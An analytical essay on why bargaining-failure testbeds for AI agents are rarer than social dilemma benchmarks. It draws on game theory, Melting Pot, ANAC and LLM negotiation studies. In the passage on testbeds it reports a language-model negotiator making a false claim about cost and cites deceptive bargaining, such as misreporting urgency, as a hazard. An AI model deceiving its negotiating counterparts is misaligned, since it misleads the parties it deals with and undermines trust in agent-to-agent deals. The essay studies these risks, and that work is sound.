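# Why bargaining-failure testbeds are scarce compared with commons and social dilemma benchmarks

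## Social dilemmas, bargaining problems and the ways bargaining fails

Researchers who study cooperation between artificial agents mostly use multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. Most of these environments are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A typical example is a fishing ground that the agents can deplete. Far fewer environments pose a bargaining problem, in which every party would gain from a deal but the parties prefer different deals and may fail to reach one.

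The scarcity has four possible explanations. Researchers have no agreed measure of success in bargaining; bargaining games have many equilibria, which makes agents hard to rank; the field took its test environments from one laboratory, DeepMind; and the missing environments take more work to build. No published study appears to test any of these directly, so much of the case for each is inference. All four depend on the difference between social dilemmas and bargaining problems, which a few small tables can show.

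### Three payoff tables

Each cell below holds two numbers, the first for the player who picks the row and the second for the player who picks the column. The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same goes for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both players would rather have 3, 3. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and 1, 1 fails that test. (The lopsided 5, 0 passes it, so efficiency is not the same thing as fairness.)

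The cell with payoffs 3, 3 is undisputedly the cooperative outcome. A welfare function turns all parties' payoffs into one number, and the usual ones (the sum, the minimum and the product) are all highest there. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) explains that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation because the prospect of retaliation can outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. Repetition also allows unequal arrangements in which one side gets away with an occasional defection, but equal cooperation stands out so clearly that these rarely tempt agent designers. A sequential social dilemma spreads the same temptation to defect over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperation is a policy, or a whole way of behaving, rather than a single move.

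Now suppose two people want to attend a concert together. Row prefers Bach, Column prefers Stravinsky, and neither enjoys going alone.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both shared concerts are Pareto-efficient equilibria, but the players rank them in opposite orders. This makes the game a bargaining problem, defined as one with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences, and a worse outcome if they fail to settle on one. The zeros are the disagreement point, the payoffs the players get without an agreement. The surplus is the total gain over the disagreement point, which is 5 at either concert.

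The players can solve this version by tossing a coin that both can see and going to whichever concert it selects. Each then expects 2.5, the total stays at 5, and neither has grounds for complaint. Without the coin, and without talking, the only equilibrium that treats the two players alike has each going to the concert he or she prefers with probability 3/5. They then meet 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than the 2 either would get by giving way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that lotteries and taking turns could in principle split many disputes that look indivisible, and that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

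The third table shows the asymmetric variant, in which a small change to the numbers removes the easy solution. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this variant as a minimal case of a dispute over fairness.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

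The welfare functions now come apart:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach together | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky together | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin (expected payoffs) | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, and maximising the product of the payoffs, a classic compromise in bargaining theory, favours the coin flip. Each principle is reasonable, but if one player maximises the total and the other maximises the minimum, they go to different concerts and get nothing, even though neither was greedy.

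If Row could pay Column 1.5 out of the 4, each would have 2.5, which would settle most of the dispute. But Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, warned that goods are divisible and compensation is possible more often in economic examples than in life. In his example, running a neighbourhood scout troop takes one man ten hours a week, and each of two neighbours values it at eight hours. The troop may well never start, because neighbours do not usually pay each other for that sort of thing.

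### How parties miss a deal they all want

Bargaining fails when the parties end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some agreement they could have reached. Schelling traced the problem to the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one party would have accepted a little less rather than lose the bargain, and the other party knows it. The parties therefore find "no resting place" by logic alone, and the result depends on expectations and tactics.

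Bargaining can fail because the parties hold **different norms of fairness**, even when neither has private information. Two friends who know each other's finances find a flat at 1,800 a month. She earns twice as much as he does and proposes that they pay 900 each. He proposes that she pay 1,200 and he pay 600, in proportion to income. Both would be better off with either split than staying where they are, but each thinks the other's split is unjust, and while they argue the landlord lets the flat to someone else.

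Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that rejecting an unfair offer can be strategic even when the offer is better than nothing, because a party known to refuse unfair offers is harder to exploit. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by deviating against a given agent. A concert-goer who always follows the other person's choice is highly exploitable, because a partner who had been taking turns can stop doing so. Torges also cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Torges considers the evidence that people from different cultures bargain worse with each other to be weak, because ordinary distrust of strangers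 would produce the same pattern.

Learning agents acquire their conventions in training. In self-play, researchers test an agent with copies of itself or with its training partners; in cross-play, they test it with agents trained separately. If one group of agents has settled on Bach and another on Stravinsky, both appear faultless in self-play, and the conflict between them shows up only in cross-play.

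Bargaining can also fail without a dispute over fairness, because of **private information**, meaning facts about a party's values, strength or alternatives that the other party cannot observe. Suppose a woman is willing to sell her car for 5,000. Half the likely buyers would pay up to 5,500 and half up to 8,000, and she cannot tell them apart. If she asks just under 5,500, she is certain to sell and gains about 500. If she asks just under 8,000, she gains about 3,000 half the time, or 1,500 on average. She therefore does better on average by asking the higher price, but half the time she loses a sale that would have left both sides better off.

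The buyer with the lower limit can say that 5,500 is all he has, but the buyer with the higher limit would say the same. Fearon built his account of war around this difficulty. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or fight over it, at a cost of $20 each and with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both sides do better with any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In the tables' terms, the disagreement point is 30, 30 and the surplus is 40. But if each side is privately sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

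Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain the fight, since both sides would gain by pooling what they know. They fail to do so because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. If one side softened its demands whenever the other claimed to be resolute, every opponent would claim to be resolute, and the claim would carry no information. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A costly signal such as mobilising troops is more believable, but partly because it raises the risk of war. Economists have also proved that, under fairly general conditions, some worthwhile trades will fall through whatever the rules of negotiation.

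Bargaining can also fail when the parties know each other's values, if they make **incompatible commitments**. A commitment binds a party's later behaviour in a way that others can observe or verify. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, so he would refuse it, and a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has strengthened his position by limiting his own choices. The seller can likewise commit to accepting no less than $19,000. If they negotiate by post and each signs a binding letter before the other's arrives, there is no sale, though both know that any price between $16,000 and $19,000 would have suited them. Wage talks carry the same risk when union leaders stir up their members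 so much that the leaders could not accept a lower wage even if they wanted to.

Fearon's "commitment problem" sounds similar to "incompatible commitments" but is nearly the opposite. It arises when a party cannot bind itself, as when a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to reopen the deal. In Schelling's example of the crossed letters, bargaining fails because both parties have already bound themselves to incompatible positions. Below, "incompatible commitments" has Schelling's sense.

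Real disputes combine these causes. Schelling noticed that a demand for exactly $2.07½ an hour convinces nobody, whereas a demand for "profit sharing" that comes to the same amount may, because the negotiator has put a principle at stake. The fairness norm then serves as a commitment. Private information also matters, because a party can pretend to hold a principle or bluff about how firmly it is committed. An observer sees only that there was no deal, whichever cause was responsible, so an experimenter who wants to identify the cause has to control what the agents know about each other and what they can bind themselves to do.

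### How a commons differs

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource ruin it by each taking too much. People who fish the same lake may all want to preserve its stock and still overfish, because each gains by taking a little more while the others hold back. An agreement to limit fishing does not remove that temptation, so somebody has to monitor and enforce it. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The only difficulty is agreeing on a concert, and the agreement needs no enforcement, because once both players expect to meet at Bach, neither gains by going elsewhere.

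Real conflicts often contain both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Every country is tempted to leave emission cuts to the others, which is Baumann's example of a social dilemma, and countries also disagree about who should cut how much. Fishing states that have all accepted a total catch still have to divide it into quotas. The usual vocabulary tends to obscure this distinction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among parties with partly opposed interests, which includes lawsuits, wars and exhausted fisheries. That definition suits a survey of risks but is less useful for working out what a test measures, since an agent can learn never to overfish without learning how to divide the catch.

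### Testbeds, benchmarks and the worry about AI systems

A testbed is an environment in which a behaviour can be produced and studied. A benchmark is a testbed with fixed tasks, a scoring rule and comparable results. The asymmetric concert game, played for a hundred rounds by two learning agents, is already a testbed because anyone can run it and observe the agents failing to coordinate. To make it a benchmark, somebody would have to fix the payoffs and the number of rounds, decide which partners every agent must face, and choose what counts as a good score. Claims of scarcity can refer to testbeds or to benchmarks, and a field may have a fair number of testbeds for a behaviour but no benchmark.

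The demand for such tests comes largely from people who worry about conflict between AI systems built by different developers. Torges argues that this danger remains even if each system does what its developers want. Neither government in the Cuban Missile Crisis wanted nuclear war, yet they came close to one. Greater intelligence may not remove the danger either, because two systems that disagree about the fair division must first agree on a method for settling the disagreement, and each method favours one of them. Torges presents these arguments as a sketch and accepts that similar training might make systems compatible without anyone planning it. Whether it does is worth testing, since even the same training procedure can produce incompatible rules from different random starting points. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI systems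 and people. He expects disagreement about relative strength to be unusually common in such conflicts because AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, although some systems already deal with each other and others soon will. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each holding information and authority that the other could not see, and identifies 20 kinds of failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists deceptive bargaining as a hazard, such as misreporting how urgently one needs a shared resource, though its evidence for this comes from simulations. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), language models haggle over a single good, and one negotiation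 between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller includes a false claim about cost. In the same experiments, Sonnet tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal. This never happened when the agents had full information, and safeguards blocked every attempt. Without those safeguards, a test that counted only completed deals would have scored all 13 as successes.

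## How large the imbalance is

### Two claims, from 2021 and 2023

Two groups of researchers have complained that the usual test environments leave out bargaining. In mixed-motive environments, agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Stastny and colleagues wrote in November 2021 that the ones used in most research "have a single cooperative outcome on which all agents can agree". Two years later, *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a variant of the board game Diplomacy for language models, stated that "most multi-agent benchmarks are either zero-sum or purely cooperative". In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always another's loss, and in a purely cooperative game all players have the same interests, so neither gives the whole group anything to bargain over.

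Stastny and colleagues thought that mixed-motive environments were common but nearly all alike, whereas Mukobi and colleagues thought that mixed-motive environments were rare. Neither abstract gives figures for its claim. The two groups also overlap, because Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, co-wrote both papers. Each group was presenting new environments to fill the gap, which gave it some reason to describe the gap as wide.

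*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) criticized reinforcement learning research for concentrating on two-player zero-sum games, which are a small part of the range of possible games. If two players have two options each and only rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority the players' interests coincide at least in part. This is a fair argument for studying more kinds of game, but it doesn't show how many bargaining environments researchers already had, which requires counting them in a benchmark.

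### Counting Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a suite of small simulated worlds from DeepMind, is the obvious benchmark to count. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, intended it to cover the full range of strategic situations that MARL researchers commonly study. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, more than doubled its size and believed this made it the largest open-source benchmark for games that need not be zero-sum. In each world, two to sixteen agents move around a grid, collect things and often zap each other with beams. The agents under test play alongside "background" players they have never met and are scored on their average reward.

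Agapiou and colleagues claim over 50 environments, and *marl-jax* (2023), a software framework for such experiments, gives the number as 50. However, there are only 49 individual descriptions. Agapiou and colleagues also chart the concepts each environment involves, but they warn that the chart is not a serious attempt at classification. Sorting the environments therefore means reading the rules and payoffs and judging where the players' main difficulty lies. The numbers in brackets count variants of the same game.

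| Main difficulty | Environments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | Clean Up, Coins, Commons Harvest (3), Externality Mushrooms, Factory of the Commons, Gift Refinements, Prisoner's Dilemma (2) | 10 |
| Coordination, where the players agree on the best outcome | Boat Race, Chemistry (4), Collaborative Cooking (7), Coop Mining, Daycare, Pure Coordination (2), Rationalizable Coordination (2), Stag Hunt (2) | 20 |
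| Competition | Hidden Agenda, Paintball (2), Predator Prey (4), Running With Scissors (3) | 10 |
| Conflict over which efficient outcome to choose | Allelopathic Harvest, Bach or Stravinsky (2), Chicken (2), Fruit Market, Territory (3) | 9 |

Clean Up is a typical social dilemma. Seven players eat apples that stop growing if nobody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and each would rather someone else did it. Coop Mining looks similar but belongs in the second row, because nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is ready to mine gold. A player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or two players can mine gold together for 8 each.

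Many people call Stag Hunt a social dilemma, because a player can retreat to a safe but smaller reward, and the Chemistry worlds leave some room for free-riding. Counting Stag Hunt, Coop Mining, Boat Race and Chemistry as social dilemmas would give 18 social dilemmas and 12 coordination games. Variants also inflate some totals, since seven of the coordination games are kitchens with different floor plans. Counting each family of variants once leaves 7, 8, 4 and 5 games in the four rows.

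What Mukobi and colleagues said of benchmarks in general is untrue of Melting Pot on any of these counts, since only about 17 of its 49 environments, roughly a third, are zero-sum or purely cooperative. Their claim may still hold for the field as a whole, where many benchmarks pit one team against another or give every agent the same reward, but Melting Pot is a well-known exception and had been out for two years when they made it. The 2021 claim is harder to judge, because the last row has nine environments, nearly as many as the ten social dilemmas, and the classification of most of the nine is debatable.

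### The doubtful cases

Bach or Stravinsky has the payoffs of the symmetric concert game (3 and 2 if the players choose the same composer, nothing if they choose different ones). In Melting Pot, the players gather tokens for either composer until one fires a beam at the other, and the mix of tokens each holds then determines the rewards. Everybody starts with one token of each kind, so a Bach fan who picks up five Bach tokens has six Bach tokens out of seven and counts as choosing Bach with probability 6/7. If her partner has gathered five Stravinsky tokens, each earns 30/49, or about 0.6. If he has gathered five Bach tokens instead, she earns about 2.2 and he earns about 1.5.

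Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem by any definition, but its tests may not measure bargaining well. In the two-player version, Agapiou and colleagues pair the agent with programs that always pick one composer, copy the agent's last choice or take turns. The agent does best by recognizing the partner's habit and adapting to it, so an agent that prefers Stravinsky is supposed to yield to a partner that always picks Bach. Reading a partner's habits is useful in bargaining, but none of these partners is also trying to work out what the agent will settle for. An agent that yielded to every stubborn partner would do well in these tests but would be easy to exploit elsewhere.

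In Chicken, two players who both yield get 3 each, and two who both fight get nothing. If only one fights, the fighter gets 5 and the other gets 2. The best reply to a fighter is to yield, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player fights and the other yields. Both are efficient, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields, so the game meets the definition of a bargaining problem. People often classify it as a social dilemma because each player is tempted to fight a partner who yields. Taking turns fighting averages 3.5 each, better than the 3 from always yielding, and Agapiou and colleagues recommend it against a partner who reciprocates.

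Allelopathic Harvest is probably the most interesting of the nine. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours. Eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green, and a berry is worth 2 to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else. The more plants share a colour, the faster that colour ripens. A field of one colour yields three times as many berries as the even mix at the start, and twice as many as a field half red and half green.

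Suppose everybody eats an equal share of the berries as they ripen, and players on a half-red, half-green field eat only their favourites. Red fans then earn half as much on this apparently fair compromise as they would on an all-red field, and green fans earn the same on both. The players also face a social dilemma, because planting takes time that each would rather spend eating.

Fruit Market comes closest to bargaining in the everyday sense. Apple farmers are better at picking apples but get more reward from bananas, and the reverse is true of banana farmers. A player can offer a number of apples for a number of bananas, and the trade goes through when someone nearby makes the matching offer. A range of prices leaves both sides better off than living on their own harvest, and the price determines how they split the gain. But with eight farmers on each side, a player who dislikes one price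 can look for another partner. In two of the four test scenarios, a single newcomer joins an established economy, where the best strategy is to accept the going rate.

Players in Territory earn income from walls painted in their own colour and make no offers to each other. Two beam hits destroy a wall for good, and two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the game, so fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, as in Fearon's account of war. Agapiou and colleagues write that players in the version with a random maze must rapidly reach "tacit agreements" about borders. In another version, each player starts in a separate room, which largely settles the borders in advance.

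Depending on how the categories are defined, Melting Pot has two to nine bargaining environments (the two are the Bach or Stravinsky pair) and ten to eighteen social dilemmas. The ratio of dilemmas to bargaining environments could be about even or as high as nine to one. Judging by the rules alone, a ratio near the middle seems right to me, but I put more weight on the scoring. The main score is average reward. Agapiou and colleagues suggest secondary measures, such as the background players' reward and how unequally reward is distributed, but none of these records whether the players missed a deal they all wanted.

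### What automated negotiation already has

Researchers in automated negotiation, who write programs that bargain on people's behalf, would find it odd to hear that bargaining testbeds are scarce. Their field has had the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which research teams enter programs that bargain against each other, since 2010. It was in its twelfth year when Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no broadly accepted benchmark. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ANAC as a widely used benchmark suite for two-party negotiation over several issues.

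The early competitions ran on GENIUS, a platform associated with Delft University of Technology where researchers can load a negotiating program, pick a scenario and run a tournament. NegMAS, a later Python library, supports more complicated arrangements, such as a supply chain league in which each program runs a factory and negotiates with suppliers and customers at the same time.

ANAC mostly uses the alternating-offers protocol, in which two parties take turns proposing complete agreements until one accepts, one walks away or time runs out. Each party has a preference profile, hidden from the other, that gives every possible agreement a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to settle a salary and a starting date. The employer cares mostly about the date and wants May, while the candidate cares mostly about the salary and would slightly prefer September.

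| Agreement | Value to employer | Value to candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Low salary, May | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| High salary, May | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Low salary, September | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High salary, September | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Each side opens with its favourite agreement. An employer who assumes that the candidate cares most about the date might concede September and hold out for the low salary. Both would be better off with the high salary and a May start, but they can find that trade only by learning from each other's offers. This does not take long with four possible agreements, but competition scenarios can have thousands, including many efficient ones that the two sides rank in opposite orders.

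A program's basic score is the average value it obtains across its negotiations with the other entrants. If time runs out, each side gets only its fallback value, which was zero in the first competition. A program that never concedes does very well when it gets a deal and earns nothing otherwise, while one that concedes at once nearly always gets a deal, but usually a poor one. Failed negotiations therefore lower a program's score, but the ranking does not show how often they happened or why.

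ANAC has most of what one would want from a bargaining testbed, including conflicting preferences over efficient outcomes, private information, a costly disagreement point and partners from rival teams. Stastny and colleagues knew the field but set it aside, saying that its negotiations were not between independently trained agents. That reason is narrow, because although many entrants follow hand-written strategies and so were not trained, their designers did not coordinate, which is the condition that matters for cross-play.

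A stronger reason to think ANAC leaves a gap is that an offer binds nobody until the other side accepts it. An agent can refuse to concede, but it cannot prove that it will keep refusing. This rules out Schelling's crossed letters, in which both sides commit to incompatible demands before hearing from each other. The protocol also enforces every agreement, so agents never have to decide whether to honor one agreement while negotiating the next.

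### Which combination is rare

MARL had its own bargaining environments before 2021. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, by Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, presented two in 2020. In divide-the-grid, two agents claim squares by walking over them, and each earns the share of the grid it claims. If either steps on a square the other has claimed, bargaining collapses and both get −1. In the paper's experiments, an agent trained to avoid risk tended to end up with a smaller share.

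In Schmid and colleagues' other environment, a seller sets the lowest price it will accept and a buyer sets the highest it will pay, and no sale happens if the seller's price is higher. In one condition, only the seller knows whether the product is of high or low quality, and the agents reached fewer deals as the buyer's uncertainty grew. The paper calls the agents independent learners because each learns without a model of the other. They still learn alongside each other, so the results do not show how agents would bargain with partners they had not trained with.

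Stastny and colleagues tested agents that had not trained together. They used the asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric bargaining version of the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. Always collecting the cooperation coin maximises the total reward. Under a norm that also takes equality into account, the disadvantaged agent can sometimes take a disagreement coin without punishment, but an agent trained only to maximise the total may treat this as cheating. Each agent knows the other's rewards, so private information cannot explain a breakdown.

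Benac and colleagues built the closest thing to a test of commitment. Players take turns choosing a partner and proposing actions that both will commit to. Once the partner accepts, nobody can undo the commitments. Rewards come only at the end and depend on which shared goals the accumulated commitments meet. The score is the total gain over a baseline in which nobody negotiates. Some instances come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise.

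The table compares these environments and a few from Melting Pot on six features. The "partners" column shows whether agents meet others that were trained or written separately, and the "breakdown" column shows whether the researchers report failure to agree as a result in its own right. The selection favours likely counterexamples, so the proportions are not representative of the field.

| Environment | Conflicting efficient equilibria | Costly disagreement | Private information | Binding commitment | Partners | Breakdown |
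|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest: Open | No | No | Limited view | No | Yes | No |
| Bach or Stravinsky in the matrix | Yes | Yes | Limited view | Partly | Yes | No |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Yes | Yes | Limited view | No | Yes | No |
| Fruit Market | Yes | Yes | Limited view | No | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
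| Divide-the-grid | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Reports shares |
| Seller and buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ANAC, two parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| NegMAS supply chain league | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Benac and colleagues' games | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Some entries need explaining. Melting Pot agents see only a window of the map around them, which hides distant events but is a much weaker restriction than private information about how much a deal is worth. Gathering tokens in Bach or Stravinsky commits a player to a composer for the next encounter, but the partner cannot inspect the tokens and the game resets them afterwards. A claimed square in divide-the-grid is visible and permanent, but it settles only a small part of the division. In the supply chain league, a signed contract limits what a factory can promise next,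 but it is an agreement between two parties, not a threat by one against the other.

Conflict over efficient outcomes and losses from disagreement are both fairly easy to find. But none of the eleven environments combines private information about values, commitments that the other side can verify, separately trained partners, and results that include how often bargaining broke down. The supply chain league comes closest among the negotiation platforms. No MARL environment in the table has both private information about values and verifiable commitments.

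The gap limits what experimenters can learn about why bargaining fails. Stastny and colleagues can attribute a breakdown to clashing norms because their agents have no private information and cannot bind themselves, but the same setup prevents them from studying bluffs about a commitment or principles that a negotiator adopts for tactical advantage. An environment that let researchers switch private information and commitment on and off separately would allow both kinds of experiment. Benac and colleagues write that their game generator can hide players' preferences from one another, but in the experiments they report, every player knows the others' preferences.

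## The view that no single measure of cooperation fits bargaining

A benchmark needs a score, and social dilemmas seem to provide one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds to the usual definition of a social dilemma the condition that the group's total reward is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects. This condition makes total reward a measure of cooperation. In Commons Harvest, for example, agents pick apples that grow back only while their patch has some left. Groups of two to four agents kept total reward high in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and total reward collapsed.

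Willis and colleagues then made the agents share their rewards, and a single curve of the total reward was enough to show both the problem and its solution. In one seven-player game, the total averaged 208 when each agent kept 46 per cent of its own reward and gave the rest to the others, and 540 when each kept 29 per cent. No other setting gave a higher average, so they treat 540 as full cooperation.

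Suppose two agents learn to play the asymmetric concert game, in which going to Bach together gives 4 to Row and 1 to Column, and going to Stravinsky together gives 2 to each. They first settle on Stravinsky, then switch to Bach after more training. Total reward has risen from 4 to 5, but Column's reward has halved. Row's designer would call that progress, while Column's designer would say that their agent had learned to accept a worse outcome.

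Stastny and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge success in such games by a single welfare function, because it isn't obvious which one to use. They give this as the reason for their own scoring method. The same difficulty may have deterred other researchers from building bargaining environments. Nobody appears to have documented this, but it is a reasonable guess, since a paper about a new training method usually needs a number that goes up when the method works.

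### Four welfare functions

In the table below, V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and M₁ and M₂ are the most each could get from any outcome.

| Welfare function | Formula | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | Highest value |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | Highest value among Pareto-efficient outcomes |
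| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | Highest value |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the difference between (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) and (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | Lowest value among Pareto-efficient outcomes |

The last formula looks complicated, but it amounts to giving both players the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain.

In the asymmetric concert game, as shown earlier, the sum of the payoffs is highest at Bach, the minimum payoff is highest at Stravinsky, and the Nash product is highest when a fair coin decides between them (4.5, against 4 at either concert). The coin is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice, because both players then expect three-quarters of their maximum payoff (3 out of 4 for Row and 1.5 out of 2 for Column).

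In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the sum, the minimum and the product all favour mutual cooperation, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion with any of the three.

Welfare functions can still rule out some deals. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient equilibria, one paying 15 and 10 and the other paying 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, is more unequal, and leaves the player who gets less much worse off. They argue that it does not maximize any welfare function that treats the players alike, so a player who insists on it is unreasonable.

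### What happens when the units change

Adding two players' payoffs makes sense only if the payoffs are in the same units. If all of Column's payoffs in the asymmetric game were tripled, Column would have no reason to behave differently, because the same options would still be best and the same gambles would still be worth taking.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
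| Bach together | 4, 3 | 7 | **3** | 12 |
| Stravinsky together | 2, 6 | **8** | 2 | 12 |
| Fair coin (expected payoffs) | 3, 4.5 | 7.5 | **3** | **13.5** |

The sum and the minimum have both reversed their order of the two concerts. Every product has tripled, so the Nash ranking is the same as before. (With a weighted coin that picks Bach four times in five, each player would expect 3.6, which is the highest minimum available.)

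This matters in practice because the designer of a simulated world chooses the rewards. Making a coin worth 3 to the blue agent instead of 1 may not change how that agent should play, but it can change which outcome a benchmark counts as best. Even the unreasonable deal, which gives Row 1 point and Column 11, has the higher total if Column's points count for more than 14 times as much as Row's.

The Nash product is therefore the best candidate for a single measure. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, cite Nash's proof that the solution maximising this product is the only one that is Pareto-efficient, treats the players alike, and is unaffected by changes of scale or by the removal of options nobody chose. They also cite a later result that rational players who take turns making offers end up close to the same outcome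 if they are patient enough. Singh and colleagues adopt the Nash solution as the standard for their system, which proposes settlements for two collections of human negotiations. They report a "Nash efficiency" of 54 per cent on CaSiNo and 89 per cent on Deal or No Deal.

But a player can reasonably object to the Nash product too. Suppose Row comes to enjoy Bach twice as much, so that Bach now pays 8 and 1. The product is then highest if a weighted coin picks Bach five times in six. Column's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.17 because Row likes Bach more than before.

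The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has a different oddity. Suppose the original game gains a third event, worth 3 to Column and nothing to Row. Nobody expects the pair to settle on it, but it raises the highest payoff Column could hope for. The rule now picks Bach only one time in five, which pays Row 2.4 and Column 1.8, while the Nash choice is still the fair coin. Stastny and colleagues compare the four welfare functions on five such properties, and none has all five. Choosing a function therefore means deciding which shortcoming to accept, and the two sides of a negotiation may well decide differently.

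### A benchmark in which the welfare functions mostly agree

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by choosing games where it rarely arises. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the payoffs of one of six games. All six have two players, two choices and symmetric payoffs. One story, in which two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons, is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

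In the main results, a language model plays against itself, reading each side's version of the story separately and choosing for both. Its score is the share of stories in which the two choices produce the outcome with the highest welfare. The table gives the averages for 15 models.

| Game | Stories | Average score, using the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
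| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes (the concert game) | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |

Cobben and colleagues compare the sum, the minimum and the Nash product, and find that the same outcomes score highest on all three in 90 per cent of the stories. They therefore report only the sum in their main text and put the other two in an appendix. The measures differ only in Chicken, where mutual yielding alone has the highest minimum and the highest Nash product. It is also the only outcome with the highest sum in 61 per cent of the Chicken stories. In another 33 per cent its sum ties with those of the outcomes in which one side yields, and in about 6 per cent a one-sided outcome has a higher sum.

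The choice of welfare function can change a single model's score considerably. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 54 per cent on Chicken by the sum and 40 per cent by the minimum, although the average over all models was 77 per cent either way. Cobben and colleagues also redrew the payoffs at random while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes. The best outcome by the sum changed in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken and in none for the other games, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

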